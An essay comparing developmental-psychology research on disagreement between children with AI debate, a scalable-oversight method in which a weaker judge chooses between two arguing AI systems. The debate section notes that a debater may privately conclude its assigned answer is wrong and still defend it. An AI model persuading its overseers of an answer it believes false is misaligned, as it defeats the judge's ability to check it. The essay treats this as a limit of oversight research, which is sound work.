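# Sociocognitive conflict between peers as a precedent for AI debate before a judge

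## Two kinds of disagreement: children solving a problem together and AI systems arguing before a judge

Sociocognitive conflict is disagreement between people who are working on the same problem and have reached incompatible answers. Psychologists in Geneva gave it this name in the 1970s, when they began to test whether such disagreements help children think better. In AI debate, a much newer idea, two AI systems argue for opposing answers to a question, and a judge less capable than they are picks one. In both cases, people hope that disagreement will reveal something that one participant alone would not. Neither field appears to have treated the other as a precedent, so the comparison is an argument by analogy, and its value depends on how each arrangement works in detail.

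### Two balls of clay

An adult shows two six-year-olds a pair of clay balls, and both agree that the balls contain the same amount. The adult rolls one ball into a sausage while they watch, then asks whether either piece now has more clay. One child says the sausage has more because it is longer, and the other says the pieces still have the same amount because nobody added or removed any clay.

The second child's answer shows conservation, the understanding that a quantity stays the same when only its shape or arrangement changes. Psychologists call a child who gives and justifies such answers a conserver, and a child who does not yet do this a nonconserver. The Swiss psychologist Jean Piaget devised the clay problem and several like it. According to Macmillan's *Procedures used to test conservation of liquid quantity, solid quantity, and number*, most four- and five-year-olds agree with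 the first child and pick the longer sausage, the taller column of liquid and the longer row of objects.

The child's reasons count as well as the answer. Macmillan's *Achieving conservation* lists identity (nothing added, nothing removed) and reversibility (one could undo the change) among the operations Piaget thought a child could use here. A child may also point out that the sausage is longer but thinner, so one change makes up for the other.

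Children come to understand conservation in stages. Piaget (1976), in *Piaget's Theory*, described children watching lumps of sugar dissolve in water. Before the age of seven or eight, they thought the sugar no longer existed. Around that age, they began to think it survived as invisible grains with no weight or volume. They accepted that it had weight at nine or ten, and volume only at eleven or twelve.

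Young children's failure on these tasks is among the most secure findings in psychology. Gelman and Baillargeon (1983) noted that researchers had widely replicated the observations but still disagreed over how to characterise the difference between younger and older children. Piaget's explanation of the failure, which the Geneva psychologists built on, is one theory among several.

### Centration and equilibration

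Piaget called the first child's mistake centration, which means attending to one feature of a problem and ignoring the others. This child looks at the length of the sausage and ignores its thickness. Piaget also used the word more broadly, for a child who remains centred on his or her own actions and point of view. Such a child progresses through "successive decentrations", which let the child take up other points of view. Centration therefore covers overlooking both the thickness of the clay and what somebody else thinks about it, and a partner who happens to be looking at the thickness can help correct both mistakes.

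Equilibration is Piaget's account of how a child gets from one stable way of thinking to a better one. He thought it important enough to give it a book, Piaget (1975), in *L'Équilibration des structures cognitives*, with a subtitle that calls it the central problem of development. In outline it has three steps:

1. Equilibrium. The child has a rule, such as "longer means more", and it yields an answer every time.
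2. Disturbance. The child runs into something that the rule cannot accommodate.
3. Reorganisation. The child builds a new rule that takes in both the old feature and the troublesome one.

The textbook extract *Equilibration* follows a single child through the process, using fruit juice instead of clay. The child first judges the amount of juice by its height and says the tall glass holds more. The experimenter then varies the containers. When the tall one is as narrow as a tube, the child notices how thin it is and says it holds less. For a while the child alternates between height and width as the display changes. If the alternations come quickly enough, the child can attend to both features at once and see that a gain in one compensates for a loss in the other. The alternation is the disturbance, and the child's firm conclusion that the amounts are the same marks the reorganisation. The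 new rule keeps both of the old ones and uses each to correct the other. It isn't final either, because a more precise rule exposes gaps that a vaguer one had concealed.

When no experimenter is on hand with a set of ever narrower tubes, the disturbance has to come from somewhere else. Perret-Clermont (2022), in *Socio-cognitive conflict*, recounts a distinction drawn by Bärbel Inhelder, Piaget's colleague in Geneva. A child may expect one thing and observe another, or may have two contradictory expectations that come from different ways of handling the problem. The clay offers little of the first kind of conflict, because the sausage stays longer than the ball however long the first child looks at it.

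A partner can provide the latter kind. When the second child objects that the sausage is thinner, the first child faces a rival expectation without having to think of it. Perret-Clermont explains that the Geneva group introduced the term "sociocognitive conflict" to draw attention to the fact that children usually meet such contradictions in a shared activity or a conversation. The partners have incompatible views but need an answer that both can accept, and to reach it each has to fit their own view into a larger picture that includes the other's.

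On this account, the partner need not be an expert, or even right. Quiamzade and Mugny (2001), in *Social influence dynamics in aptitude tasks*, hold that the only requirement is that the partners' centrations oppose each other and produce conflict. The first peer experiments tested this claim by pairing children with partners who knew no more than they did.

### Why Piaget preferred equals

An adult could also have told the first child that the sausage is thinner, and would have been more reliable. But Piaget doubted that this would have the same effect. In *The Moral Judgment of the Child* (1932), he argued that adult authority reinforces a young child's self-centred thinking. The child already takes rules and words to be fixed parts of the world, and an adult who lays down rules without reasons the child can grasp gives the child more rules to treat this way. The child obeys or repeats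 the phrase, but the underlying way of thinking stays the same, and Piaget believed that only cooperation could change it.

Piaget argued that people analyse their own ideas mainly under pressure from others. Left alone, he wrote, "we are quickly satisfied" with a vague overall impression. Discussion and mutual criticism force us to analyse that impression. Children can criticise each other and expect criticism back, but few six-year-olds would try this with a teacher. When a teacher contradicts them, it is easiest to give way.

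Piaget objected to adults' authority, and age mattered only because authority usually comes with it. He accepted that an adult who discusses things "on an equal footing" and joins the child in finding out will also lead the child towards analysis, but he thought this seldom happened at school or at home. His evidence about parents was thin. He relied on a memoir, novels and psychoanalysis, admitted that systematic study was lacking, and suggested that a researcher could usefully watch families on trains on a Sunday evening.

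Sixty years later, Kruger (1992) tested the claim directly in *The Effect of Peer and Adult-Child Transactive Discussions on Moral Reasoning*. Kruger randomly assigned 48 girls, averaging about eight and a half years old, to work with either a friend of the same age or their own mother. Each pair discussed two dilemmas about fair sharing until they agreed on the best solution. Kruger interviewed each girl alone before and after the discussions and scored her reasoning on a scale where each stage is worth ten points. The groups started at similar levels, averaging 32.8 for the girls paired with friends and 32.0 for those paired with mothers. Afterwards, the averages were 35.3 and 32.5.

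That gap is less than a third of a stage and is significant on a one-tailed test (p = 0.025), so it is modest support. The transcripts are more informative. Girls criticised or developed their partner's idea unprompted in 12% of their turns with a friend and 3% of their turns with their mother. With their mothers, they more often explained themselves in reply to questions. In the mother–daughter pairs, the more the two worked on each other's ideas as equals do, the better the girl reasoned afterwards. The correlation was 0.60, but it comes from only 24 pairs, and Kruger defined this style of talk after seeing the data. This result is close to Piaget's own exception for adults who give up their authority.

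Kruger's result is limited because dilemmas about sharing have no correct answer, unlike the clay problem, and because Kruger held the final interview in the same session, so it cannot show whether the gain lasted. For disagreements over facts, Perret-Clermont offers some further support, reporting that adults can have fruitful conflicts with children if they contradict them gently and keep their attention on the problem rather than on who is in charge.

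### Debate, consultancy and scalable oversight

AI debate began as a way to address a problem with supervising AI systems. Developers train these systems partly on human feedback. People judge a system's answers, and training favours the ones they approve. This works as long as people can tell good answers from bad ones. Once a system surpasses its supervisors at a task, they may approve bad answers because they are convincing. Scalable oversight refers to methods of supervising AI systems on tasks that the supervisor cannot fully check alone, usually with AI helping to check.

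Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed AI debate in 2018, hoping that each debater would expose the flaws in the other's case. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) test a version of it in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*. Two AI systems each argue for one of two possible answers to a question, and a judge reads the exchange and decides between them. The judge may be a person or, as in their experiments, a language model standing in for one and usually weaker than the debaters.

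Suppose a judge must decide whether a sailor in a long story left his ship willingly or under orders, but has not read the story. One debater argues that he left willingly and quotes a line in which he packs his trunk the night before. The other argues that he left under orders and quotes an earlier line in which the captain tells him to pack. A software tool confirms that both lines are in the text. After a fixed number of rounds, the judge picks an answer. Without the second debater, the judge would probably have concluded from the packed trunk that the sailor left willingly.

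In consultancy, the protocol compared with debate, a single AI (the consultant) argues for one answer, and the judge may question it before deciding. Kenton and colleagues assigned the consultant the correct answer half the time and an incorrect one the other half, to simulate a bad case in which human feedback cannot tell correct answers from incorrect ones. They also had the judge answer without help, because a protocol is of little use if it doesn't improve on the judge's unaided answers.

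In the sailor example, the judge lacks information. Kenton and colleagues used some tasks like this, and others in mathematics, logic and science where the judge sees everything the debaters see but may be worse at reasoning about it. The second kind is closer to the clay task, where both children can see the whole problem but think about it differently.

### Who learns and who decides

Set beside each other, the two arrangements differ at almost every point where psychologists would look for an explanation of the children's progress.

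| | Two children and the clay | Two AI debaters and a judge |
|---|---|---|
| Who disagrees | Two partners of similar standing | Two AI systems of similar ability |
| Are positions held or assigned? | Held: each child believes the answer he or she gives | Usually assigned; in "open" debate one debater argues for the answer it would itself have chosen, and the other opposes it |
| May anyone concede? | Yes, and the task usually calls for a joint answer | No: each debater argues for its answer to the end |
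| Who should benefit? | The children who disagree | The judge, and later the AI systems that developers train on the judge's verdicts |
| What do researchers measure? | Each child's answers alone, before the discussion and again some weeks after it | Whether the judge picks the correct answer to the question under debate |

When the second child insists that the amounts are equal, that is some evidence that they are, because the child believes it. An AI debater defends whichever answer it was assigned, so the judge cannot treat its conviction as evidence and has to weigh only the arguments. In the protocol of Kenton and colleagues, the debaters also reason privately before they argue, and the judge sees only the argument. A debater could therefore work out that its answer is wrong and still defend it.

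The two kinds of disagreement are measured differently because they have different purposes. According to Perret-Clermont, the Geneva studies tested children alone before the discussion, then generally a week and a month after it. The delay served to distinguish a real change in understanding from imitation or compliance. The best sign of such a change is transfer, meaning success on new problems that the partners never discussed. In a debate, the judge is not tested later, and the verdict itself is the result. Because a judge who guesses between two answers will be right half the time, researchers average over many questions (128 for each of nine tasks in the study by Kenton and colleagues).

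Perret-Clermont stresses that peer conflict does not require one partner to be right and the other wrong. Two mistaken children may both reason better afterward. If two AI debaters are both mistaken, however, the judge has no correct answer to choose. Researchers prevent this by always making one of the two answers correct, but nobody could guarantee that in real use.

The main difficulty with the analogy is that in the classic peer studies the children who disagree are the ones who learn, while in AI debate a third party must decide. Equilibration explains how a person replaces their own answer with a better one after it conflicts with a rival answer. The judge may start with no answer, and the debaters have answers but are not asked to revise them.

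Piaget's point about equals is also hard to apply to debate. The debaters are each other's equals, but the judge, whose understanding is at stake, faces two parties who know more or reason better. Consultancy looks much like the situation Piaget distrusted, in which a superior speaks and the listener finds it easiest to agree, although the judge has the formal power to decide. Debate adds a second superior who contradicts the first. The judge cannot defer to both, and may have to examine the problem or may just defer to whichever debater sounds more competent.

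## How disagreement between partners produces progress

Doise, Mugny and Perret-Clermont (1975) reported two experiments in *Social interaction and the development of cognitive operations*. In one, the Geneva psychologists had children share juice to get them to disagree about quantities. A six- or seven-year-old who had not mastered Piaget's liquid problem poured juice for two children who had mastered it. The glasses had different shapes, and the children had to agree that everybody had the same amount to drink.

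### From two answers to one

Suppose the pourer fills every glass to the same height. The child with the narrow glass complains that it holds less because it is thin, so the pourer now has to deal with a conflicting answer.

The children have to share the juice, so they need to agree on one answer. If nobody wanted it, each child could keep their own opinion. *Conflito sócio-cognitivo e desenvolvimento cognitivo* (Mugny, Levy and Doise, 1981) describes this pressure as social as well as logical. The disagreement unsettles the child, who looks harder for a new answer if getting on with the others again depends on finding one.

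The pourer also learns from the complaint "It's thin" that width matters, though not how much juice to add. The pourer adds some, somebody protests that it is now too much, and they go back and forth until a higher level in the narrow glass makes up for its thinness. By then the group is considering height and width together, which the pourer could not do alone. More generally, Doise and colleagues hypothesized that coordinating actions with other people helps a child coordinate ideas.

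The last step comes later, when the child is alone with a new set of containers and has to think of the objection about the thin glass without a partner. If the child does, and can explain why the amounts are still equal, the reasoning no longer depends on the group.

A child can fail to learn from a disagreement at any of several steps. Bodlakova Ward (1988), in *The role of external and cognitive conflict in children's conservation learning*, recounts the psychologist John Flavell's list of the steps Piaget's theory requires. The child must notice both claims, see that they conflict, try to explain the conflict instead of clinging to the old belief, and then come up with a better idea. Many six-year-olds will miss at least one of these steps. A child may also give in to the partner, and Butera, Sommet and Darnon (2019), in *Sociocognitive Conflict Regulation*, argue that how partners handle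 a conflict determines whether they benefit from it.

### Testing children alone, before and after

Researchers test each child alone before and after the discussion to see whether the new reasoning outlasts it. In the pretest, an experimenter poses several problems and asks the child to give reasons. Children are then grouped as conservers, nonconservers, or intermediate, meaning they conserve on some problems but not on others. They then work in pairs or threes, for only 8 to 15 minutes in the early studies, according to Perret-Clermont. The posttest may include a transfer item, in which a child who argued about juice has to reason about clay or length.

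A control group takes the same tests without the joint session. This matters because children can learn from taking a test. Perret-Clermont reports that middle-class children were more likely than others to improve during the pretest, when they had met only an adult asking questions. Without a control group, a researcher would credit the partner with that improvement.

The Geneva group also deliberately put together children who did not know each other, so that neither had a reputation for being clever, and whose levels were close enough for them to understand each other. Their results therefore come from conditions that favour productive disagreement. Perret-Clermont says explicitly that putting children round a table is not enough to produce progress.

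In the juice experiment, children who had poured for others were significantly more likely to progress than children in the control group, and the gains were still there a month later. Weinstein (1984), in *Social Interaction, Verbal Communication, and Cognitive Development*, adds that more than half of the children who now conserved gave at least one argument that nobody had used during the sharing. When Perret-Clermont repeated the experiment, children who had come to conserve liquid also conserved clay and length.

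Bodlakova Ward describes a similar, earlier experiment from Frank Murray's *Acquisition of Conservation through Social Interaction* (1972). Murray tested 108 children and then put each nonconserver with two conservers. He gave the trios the pretest problems again and told them they could not have a score until all three agreed. A week later he tested every child alone, on the old problems and on new ones, and scores had risen on every form of the test.

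Murray had no control group. He compared the scores with published norms, but norms cannot show how much these children would have gained just from taking the test a second time. The trios also mixed several influences, because the nonconserver heard an opposing view, heard the correct answer with reasons for it, and faced a majority of two to one. Murray admitted that he could not tell what the children had learned from the discussion that helped them later. Even the conservers, who had made a few mistakes on the pretest, improved, and Mugny and colleagues attributed this to practice.

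### The toy village

The other experiment by Doise and colleagues used a model village, which became the standard task in Geneva. The experimenter arranges a few toy houses on a cardboard base, where a coloured mark near one corner represents a lake. The child must build the same village on another base, set at a right angle to the first. A man walking out of the lake should find every house in the same place in both villages. In the harder version, the experimenter turns the model round so that the lake is on the opposite side, and a child who ignores the lake puts the houses in the wrong places.

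Children at the lowest level ignore the lake. Intermediate children realise that it matters but, in another case of centration, get only one relation right, either left and right or front and back. Doise and colleagues found that two children working together could build the village correctly when children of the same age working alone could not. The pairs did better than any individual's ability would predict, so the better child in each pair did not account for the result.

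Mugny and Doise followed this in 1978 with an experiment on which pairings help children progress. They tested children aged five to seven, paired them in different combinations of levels, asked each pair to agree on how to build a village, and tested each child alone a week later. Weinstein reports that two low-level children made no progress together. They used the same strategy and had nothing to disagree about. When a low-level child worked with an intermediate one, both improved, although neither had been able to build the village on the pretest.

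Low-level children who worked with an advanced partner made no progress either. They saw the correct solution but learned less than children whose partner was half wrong. Mugny and Doise found that the advanced child tended to build the village alone and ignore the other's remarks, so the low-level child did not have to reconcile the correct solution with their own.

Another possible explanation was that the correct solution was too far beyond these children. Mugny and colleagues tested this in 1981 by having an adult build the correct village while repeatedly questioning the child about it. Of 14 low-level children, 12 improved, so the solution was within their reach as long as somebody involved them in working it out.

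### When both partners are wrong

If a partner helps only by supplying the right answer, two children who are both wrong should learn nothing from each other. The Geneva group tested this in 1976 with two equal rulers laid side by side. When one ruler slid forward, a nonconserver said that it was now longer and pointed to the end that stuck out. The adult then pointed to the opposite end, where the other ruler stuck out, and said that ruler was longer.

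The adult's answer was as wrong as the child's, and for the same kind of reason. Weinstein reports that these children still made progress, both immediately afterwards and on a delayed test, while the control group did not. Children who heard a correct answer from the adult also progressed. The great majority of the children's explanations could not have been copied from the adult.

These two mistakes complement each other, which makes them much more useful than many other pairs of wrong answers. The child has noticed that one ruler extends further at one end, and the adult points out that it falls short at the other. Somebody who keeps both observations in mind has the whole explanation, although neither person has given it.

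In a further study, *When two wrongs make a right* (1982), Ames and Murray used four procedures to expose nonconservers to information that contradicted their answers, according to Bodlakova Ward. Scores rose significantly under all four and were highest among children who had talked the problems over with another child. But the gains were modest. The best group, second-graders who had discussed the problems, averaged only 8.25 out of 18. That average could mean that most of these children half understood conservation, or that a few had mastered it and the rest had learned little.

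The 1981 village experiment shows more clearly what a child can gain from a partner who is wrong. Mugny and colleagues studied 72 children at the lowest level, aged between five and six years eight months. Some worked alone. The others each built a village next to an adult, who then built one too and defended it. The adult's village was correct, partly correct, systematically wrong, or absurd. The systematically wrong village was worse than the child's own, because the adult moved the houses across without turning them. In the absurd village, the houses' positions had no sensible relation to the model.

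The adult kept the argument going in every case, so the child could not end it by agreeing. If the child preferred their own village, the adult defended the rival one. If the child adopted the adult's view, the adult said that it might be mistaken. The researchers counted how many children improved on at least one problem.

| The village the adult built | Improved straight afterwards | Improved about two weeks later |
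|---|---|---|
| Correct | 12 of 14 | 11 of 13 |
| Partly correct | 8 of 14 | 6 of 14 |
| Systematically wrong | 10 of 15 | 8 of 15 |
| Absurd | 2 of 15 | 2 of 11 |
| None (child worked alone) | 3 of 14 | 3 of 11 |

Imitation cannot explain why the ten children improved after arguing with somebody whose village was worse than theirs. But contradiction alone was not enough, since almost nobody improved when the adult argued just as hard for the absurd village. The rival answer apparently needs some logic that the child can follow and compare with their own.

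The later test weakens this result, because after two weeks only the children who had seen the correct village were significantly ahead of those who had worked alone. Several children had missed that test, which made any difference harder to detect. In a follow-up with slightly younger children, Mugny and colleagues used the systematically wrong village again and gave some children a second session. The children who had two sessions stayed significantly ahead of the comparison group, but those who had argued only once did not.

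Older students can also correct each other's mistakes. In *Two wrongs may make a right ... If they argue together!*, Schwarz, Neuman and Biezuner (2000) asked 30 low-achieving tenth-graders which of two decimals was larger. One student might believe that the longer decimal is always larger, and another that the shorter one is. If they compare 0.4 and 0.125, the first student will be wrong and the second will be right by luck. If they compare 0.4 and 0.85, the first will be right by luck and the second will be wrong. A set of problems that includes both kinds will therefore show that both rules are wrong.

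Schwarz and colleagues designed a card task to expose such differences, and tested the students alone two days later. Among the seven pairs whose partners had different misconceptions, at least one wrong student became right. Among the four pairs in which one partner was already right, only one wrong student did, and pairs with the same misconception did not change. These samples were small, but the researchers confirmed the effect with another 72 students.

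They concluded that two partners who are both wrong can reach the right answer if they disagree, use different strategies and can test their ideas. In a case study, the students tested theirs with a calculator. This helped considerably, because they could find out that a rule had failed even if neither of them knew the correct one, while the children arguing about the village had only each other's opinions to go on.

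### Passing on the answer

The simplest rival explanation is that the child who knows the answer tells the one who doesn't, which fits the results from Murray's 1972 trios. Botvin and Murray drew this conclusion in 1975, after finding that nonconservers who only watched a discussion gained as much as those who took part. They thought learning by example explained both results more simply than conflict did.

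Silverman and Stone's experiment, which Weinstein also describes, supports the same conclusion. In 1972 they paired third-grade conservers and nonconservers on problems about area and tested them a month later. The nonconservers who had accepted the right answer still gave it. But in all their answers to new problems, they gave only one argument that a partner had not already supplied. In the juice experiment, more than half of the successful children produced an argument of their own, so Silverman and Stone's result looks much more like passing on an answer.

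Weinstein tried to separate the explanations by leaving out conservers. He tested first-graders on six problems and gave a point only for a correct answer with a sound reason. He paired 20 nonconservers, who had scored 0 or 1, with 20 intermediate children, who had scored 2 or 3. Each pair discussed the problems and had to agree on an answer. About two weeks later, the nonconservers had gained 3.5 points on average and the intermediate children 2.35. Children who took the same tests and worked on the problems alone gained almost nothing.

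Seventeen of the 20 intermediate children went on to reach the level of conservers, which is hard to explain as the result of teaching because their partners knew less than they did. The case is less clear for the nonconservers, because an intermediate child who solves two problems out of six has at least one sound reason to pass on. Weinstein therefore checked the recordings for what each child had said and heard. Fifteen of the 20 nonconservers and 14 of the 20 intermediate children gave at least one sound explanation on the posttest that they had neither heard nor offered before. This is good evidence that they had not just memorised their partners' words, although a child who has learned a rule from someone else can also explain it in a new way.

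In their 1977 experiments, Murray, Ames and Botvin separated what children said from what they believed by having nonconservers pretend to be conservers in front of another child, and conservers pretend to be nonconservers. The nonconservers improved but the conservers did not get worse, so children do not simply come to believe whatever they argue. Bodlakova Ward points out, however, that the experimenter had taught the nonconservers the correct rule so that they could play the part, and they may just have recognised that it was true.

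Answers that children get from an adult may also be less secure. Perret-Clermont describes an experiment by Michèle Grossen in which an adult taught some children strategies by demonstration, and those children then worked with novices. The novices made the most progress, while the children the adult had taught regressed. In a later version, the adult helped only when needed and built on what the child was already doing, and the children no longer regressed. The style of teaching therefore seems to matter more than the fact that an adult did it.

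### Bryant's objection

Peter Bryant argued in 1982, against the conflict theory, that children make progress when their strategies agree rather than when they conflict. As Bodlakova Ward explains, he thought children could learn from a contradiction that something was wrong, but not what was right. A child has some reason to trust two methods that give the same result, but if the results differ, either method or both could be wrong. Bryant taught children to measure lengths and found that conflict between two strategies did not make them more willing to measure, but that their measurements improved when the strategies agreed.

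Bryant studied conflicts between two strategies that the same child used, so he did not test what a partner adds. But the logical point applies to any disagreement, including one between AI debaters. A judge who hears them contradict each other knows that at least one is wrong, but not which.

The results from the absurd village support Bryant, because the children there were often contradicted and learned almost nothing. The results from the rulers and the systematically wrong village count against the strong version of his view, because children improved even though nobody agreed with them or gave them the right answer. But they had more than a contradiction to work with. The adult who pointed to the other end of the ruler gave the child the missing half of the problem, and the decimal students could see from a calculator which answers were wrong. Conflict seems to help when it comes with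 information for resolving it, which makes it hard to say how much of the benefit comes from the conflict and how much from the information.

### The missing measure of conflict

This assumes that the children notice the conflict. The Norwegian psychologist Jan Smedslund found in 1961 that they might not. He rolled a ball of clay into a sausage and then removed a piece, which should have left a child torn between "more, because it's longer" and "less, because you took some away". The children hardly ever hesitated. They went by how the clay looked, and only four of the 15 learned to conserve. Adrien Pinard, another psychologist whom Bodlakova Ward cites, thought young children "quite impermeable to contradictions".

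Children find a partner who complains harder to ignore than a lump of clay, but most of the peer researchers never checked whether the children experienced a conflict. They put together children whose pretest answers differed and assumed that a conflict followed. Bodlakova Ward's main criticism of the Geneva studies is that they contain no separate measure of conflict, so talk, handling the materials, compliance and conflict itself are all possible causes of the gains. Murray, who had spent a decade on the subject, similarly wrote in 1983 that the question was always whether the child, not the researcher, had experienced the conflict.

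Emler and Valiant noticed in 1982 that some of their pairs hardly disagreed, at least openly. In a second experiment, they counted a disagreement each time a child moved a piece that the partner had placed. Children in pairs improved, but no more than children who worked alone on a task designed to give them conflicting views of it. In 1979, by contrast, Doise and Mugny had found that pairs who sat facing each other progressed more than single children who were allowed to walk round the table and see the village from both sides. Emler and Valiant suggested that differences in task and culture might explain the discrepancy, but it remains unclear whether the conflict has to involve another person.

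Weinstein recorded his 20 pairs and counted every statement that contradicted what the partner had just said. He expected the children who disagreed most to gain most, but the correlation between disagreement and gain was −0.15, which is not significant. Nonconservers gained an average of 3.83 points in the six pairs that never disagreed aloud, 4.12 in pairs with one to ten disagreements, and 2.33 in pairs with more than ten. Hearing more disagreements backed by a correct explanation made no significant difference either.

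This result is awkward for the theory, which Weinstein himself believed in. He suggested that the pairs had disagreed too little, or that he needed a more sensitive measure. With 20 pairs, he could easily have missed a moderate relationship. Perret-Clermont allows that partners may coordinate their views silently, so a pair might have a conflict that the recording doesn't capture. But if conflict can be present without anybody showing it, almost any result would fit the theory. Weinstein's study found real gains but only weak evidence that conflict caused them.

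Glachan (1983), in *Peer Interaction*, studied video recordings of children working on puzzles, including the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another. Unlike Weinstein, Glachan found a connection: verbally countering a partner's judgement strongly predicted how well a child did later. This may be because puzzles that take many moves give partners more to argue about than a question with three possible answers.

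How people handle a disagreement may matter more than how often they disagree. In 1986, Bearison, Magzamen and Filardo tried to repeat the Geneva results with a spatial task, and found that children in pairs did no better than children working alone. They then compared the pairs that had gained with those that had not. They proposed that partners need to give reasons for their objections, disagree neither too little nor too much, and both take part in the disagreement. They formed these ideas after seeing the results, so confirming them would take a new experiment.

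Research on moral dilemmas gives them some support. Weinstein cites work by Berkowitz and Gibbs, who found that pairs progressed most when each partner worked on the other's reasoning. Kruger later counted how often friends and mothers talked this way. Damon and Killen found that pairs who mostly contradicted each other were less likely to advance. The children who advanced tended to accept and rework each other's ideas. For conservation, *Conservation and conversation types* (2007) likewise links a nonconserver's progress to the type of conversation that develops between the children.

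### Results across studies

The most useful overview is a 2020 meta-analysis by Tenenbaum and colleagues, which combined 71 studies of peer interaction with 7,103 participants aged 4 to 18. On average, participants who worked with peers did 0.40 standard deviations better than those in other conditions. Clearing House Unterricht's *Alone, in pairs, or in groups* (2023) gives the figures by subject area. The effect was largest for conservation, at 0.98 across only nine studies, and was −0.03 for spatial reasoning across eight studies, but the differences between areas were not significant.

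However, peers have no advantage over an adult. In ten comparisons, peer groups scored 0.30 standard deviations lower than children who each worked with an adult (confidence interval −0.70 to 0.10). This does not support Piaget's preference for equals as a general rule about learning, though it does not show that adults are better either.

The average effect is 0.14 in studies that tested children immediately and 0.40 in studies that waited, though the difference is not significant. The Geneva group would have hoped for a larger delayed effect, because one would expect the effect to fade if children were only repeating what they had heard. But the immediate and delayed results come mostly from different studies, so they do not show the same children improving over time.

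The clearest difference was between studies that told children to reach a consensus, where the effect was 0.61, and those that did not, where it was 0.17. This difference is significant, and it fits the Geneva account, in which children coordinate their views because they need one answer. It could also arise because children who must agree listen more carefully, as Bodlakova Ward suggested, or because studies that require consensus differ in other ways from those that don't. Requiring consensus also carries a risk, since a pair of children can satisfy the requirement as soon as one of them gives in. AI debaters avoid this risk because they never have to agree.

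## When disagreement ends in capitulation

A person capitulates when they adopt a partner's answer without finding the reasons for it convincing. Psychologists who study learning mostly call this compliance. People capitulate, or refuse to change their answer, because a disagreement about a problem is usually also about the people trying to solve it.

### Which answer, and which person

The clay problem, the toy village and most schoolwork have a correct answer that the partners don't know for certain, and whoever gets it wrong looks less able than whoever gets it right. *Epistemic and relational conflicts in sharing identical vs. complementary information* (Darnon, Buchs and Butera, 2002) explains that disagreement over such a problem therefore raises both the question of which answer is right and the question of who is more competent. A child who thinks the sausage has more clay and hears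 a friend say otherwise has a reason to look at the clay again, but also a reason to worry about looking stupid.

That worry can leave little attention for the clay. Darnon and colleagues describe a 1995 experiment in which Butera and Mugny gave everyone the same reasoning problem, showed them another person's solution, and asked them to award points for competence to themselves and to the other person. Some participants could give each person up to 100 points. Others had to divide 100 points between the two, which turned the task into a contest. Those who scored each person separately gave moderate and equal scores, and made more use of the most informative way to test their hypothesis. Those who had to divide the points favoured themselves and tested their hypothesis less well.

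Partners who disagree can work out which answer is right and why (epistemic regulation), or they can treat the disagreement as a question of who is more competent (relational regulation). *How Would Pyrrho have been Socially Valued?* (Sommet, Quiamzade and Butera, 2017) distinguishes two forms of relational regulation. In competitive regulation, people who think they can hold their own defend their answer and dismiss the other one. People who doubt that they can do so adopt the other person's answer, which is called protective regulation because it spares them a defeat.

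Suppose Nadia and Tom are doing an exercise about a shop that raises the price of a coat by 20% and then cuts the new price by 20%. Nadia thinks the coat is back at its old price, while Tom thinks it is now cheaper.

The conversation might go well. Nadia says, "I thought they'd cancel out. Why don't they?" Tom says the cut is 20% of a bigger number. They try it with a £100 coat, which goes up to £120 and then down by £24, to £96.

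The disagreement might also turn into a contest. "Up 20, down 20, it's obvious," Nadia says. "You've never understood percentages," says Tom. Each repeats their own answer, and neither mentions that the cut applies to the higher price.

Or Nadia might say, "You're better at this than me. Just put cheaper."

Nadia and Tom hand in the same correct answer whether she has understood it or just given in to him. A teacher could find out which by asking her alone about a coat whose price rises by 50% and then falls by 50%. If Tom had given in to her, they would have agreed just as amicably on the wrong answer.

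Giving in also affects how other people see the person who does it. Sommet and colleagues showed 119 first-year psychology students three questionnaires, supposedly from students who had disagreed with somebody about the causes of bipolar disorder. One had tried to combine both views, another had held out and the third had given way. On a seven-point scale, the raters found the student who held out less likeable than the one who gave way (2.95 against 4.32) but more competent (3.90 against 3.42). The student who tried to combine the views scored highest for competence, at 4.31, and was about as likeable as the one who gave way.

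The raters had no information about who had the better case, so the student looked more competent just for holding out. This was a single study, and the raters saw ticked boxes instead of a live argument. Still, anyone judging between two sides could make the same mistake.

### Doubting the answer or doubting the person

Earlier researchers had mostly inferred the type of regulation from how partners behaved, which makes it hard to tell whether hostile argument prevents learning or failing to learn makes people hostile. Darnon and colleagues therefore set out to provoke each type of conflict.

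The researchers asked 124 first-year psychology students, all women, to each study two short texts on social psychology with a partner. The partner was a confederate, an assistant posing as another student. After ten minutes of reading, one of the two spent eight minutes explaining the text while the other listened, asked questions and added ideas. They swapped roles for the other text.

The confederate had three prepared objections to each text, which she worded differently for different students without changing their content. With some, she questioned her own understanding: "I am not sure I have understood the difference between those two conditions." With others, she questioned theirs, for instance by mentioning theories that contradicted the text and asking whether they had never heard of them. With a control group, she raised no objections and only rephrased what one of them had said.

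The researchers also varied what each partner had read. About half the students had identical information, because both partners read both texts. The rest had complementary information, so each partner read only one text and had to learn the other from her partner's explanation. All the students took a 12-question multiple-choice test straight after the discussions and again four weeks later. Marks could range from −3 to 12.

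| Average mark | No conflict | Epistemic conflict | Relational conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complementary information, straight afterwards | 7.40 | 8.44 | 6.99 |
| Complementary information, four weeks later | 7.12 | 7.79 | 5.75 |
| Identical information, straight afterwards | 7.75 | 7.91 | 7.36 |
| Identical information, four weeks later | 6.74 | 6.19 | 6.42 |

Students noticed about as much disagreement in the epistemic condition as in the relational one, so the conditions differed in the kind of conflict, not the amount. They rated their relationship with the confederate at 5.82 out of 7 after epistemic conflict, 5.30 after no conflict and 4.82 after relational conflict. Disagreement by itself evidently did not spoil the relationship, since students rated it higher with a partner who objected politely than with one who never objected.

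The clearest effect on learning appeared after four weeks, among students with complementary information. Those who had faced relational conflict scored two marks lower than those who had faced epistemic conflict, and 1.4 marks lower than those who had faced no conflict. Both differences are significant. Students whose competence was attacked would therefore have learned more from a partner who raised no objections.

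Among students with identical information, the type of conflict made no difference. They had read both texts and could ignore the confederate, whereas the others needed her to explain one of the texts. Darnon and colleagues also suspect that partners who have read the same thing compare themselves with each other even when they talk politely. Buchs and Butera (2004), in *Socio-cognitive conflict and the role of student interaction in learning*, found a sharper contrast in two further studies. Confrontations between students helped when their information was complementary and did harm when it was identical. In AI debate, a judge who has not read the story depends on the debaters much as the students with complementary information depended on the confederate, though the debaters attack each other's case rather than the judge's ability.

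The experiment provides weaker evidence that epistemic conflict helps. Students who faced it did not score significantly higher than the control group on either test. Perhaps the confederate objected too mildly, or explained her own text so well that students had little left to gain. The overall effect of the type of conflict also fell just short of significance on both tests, so the main finding depends on the students with complementary information. The test questions were about the texts themselves, so they demanded less understanding than the new problems in the conservation studies.

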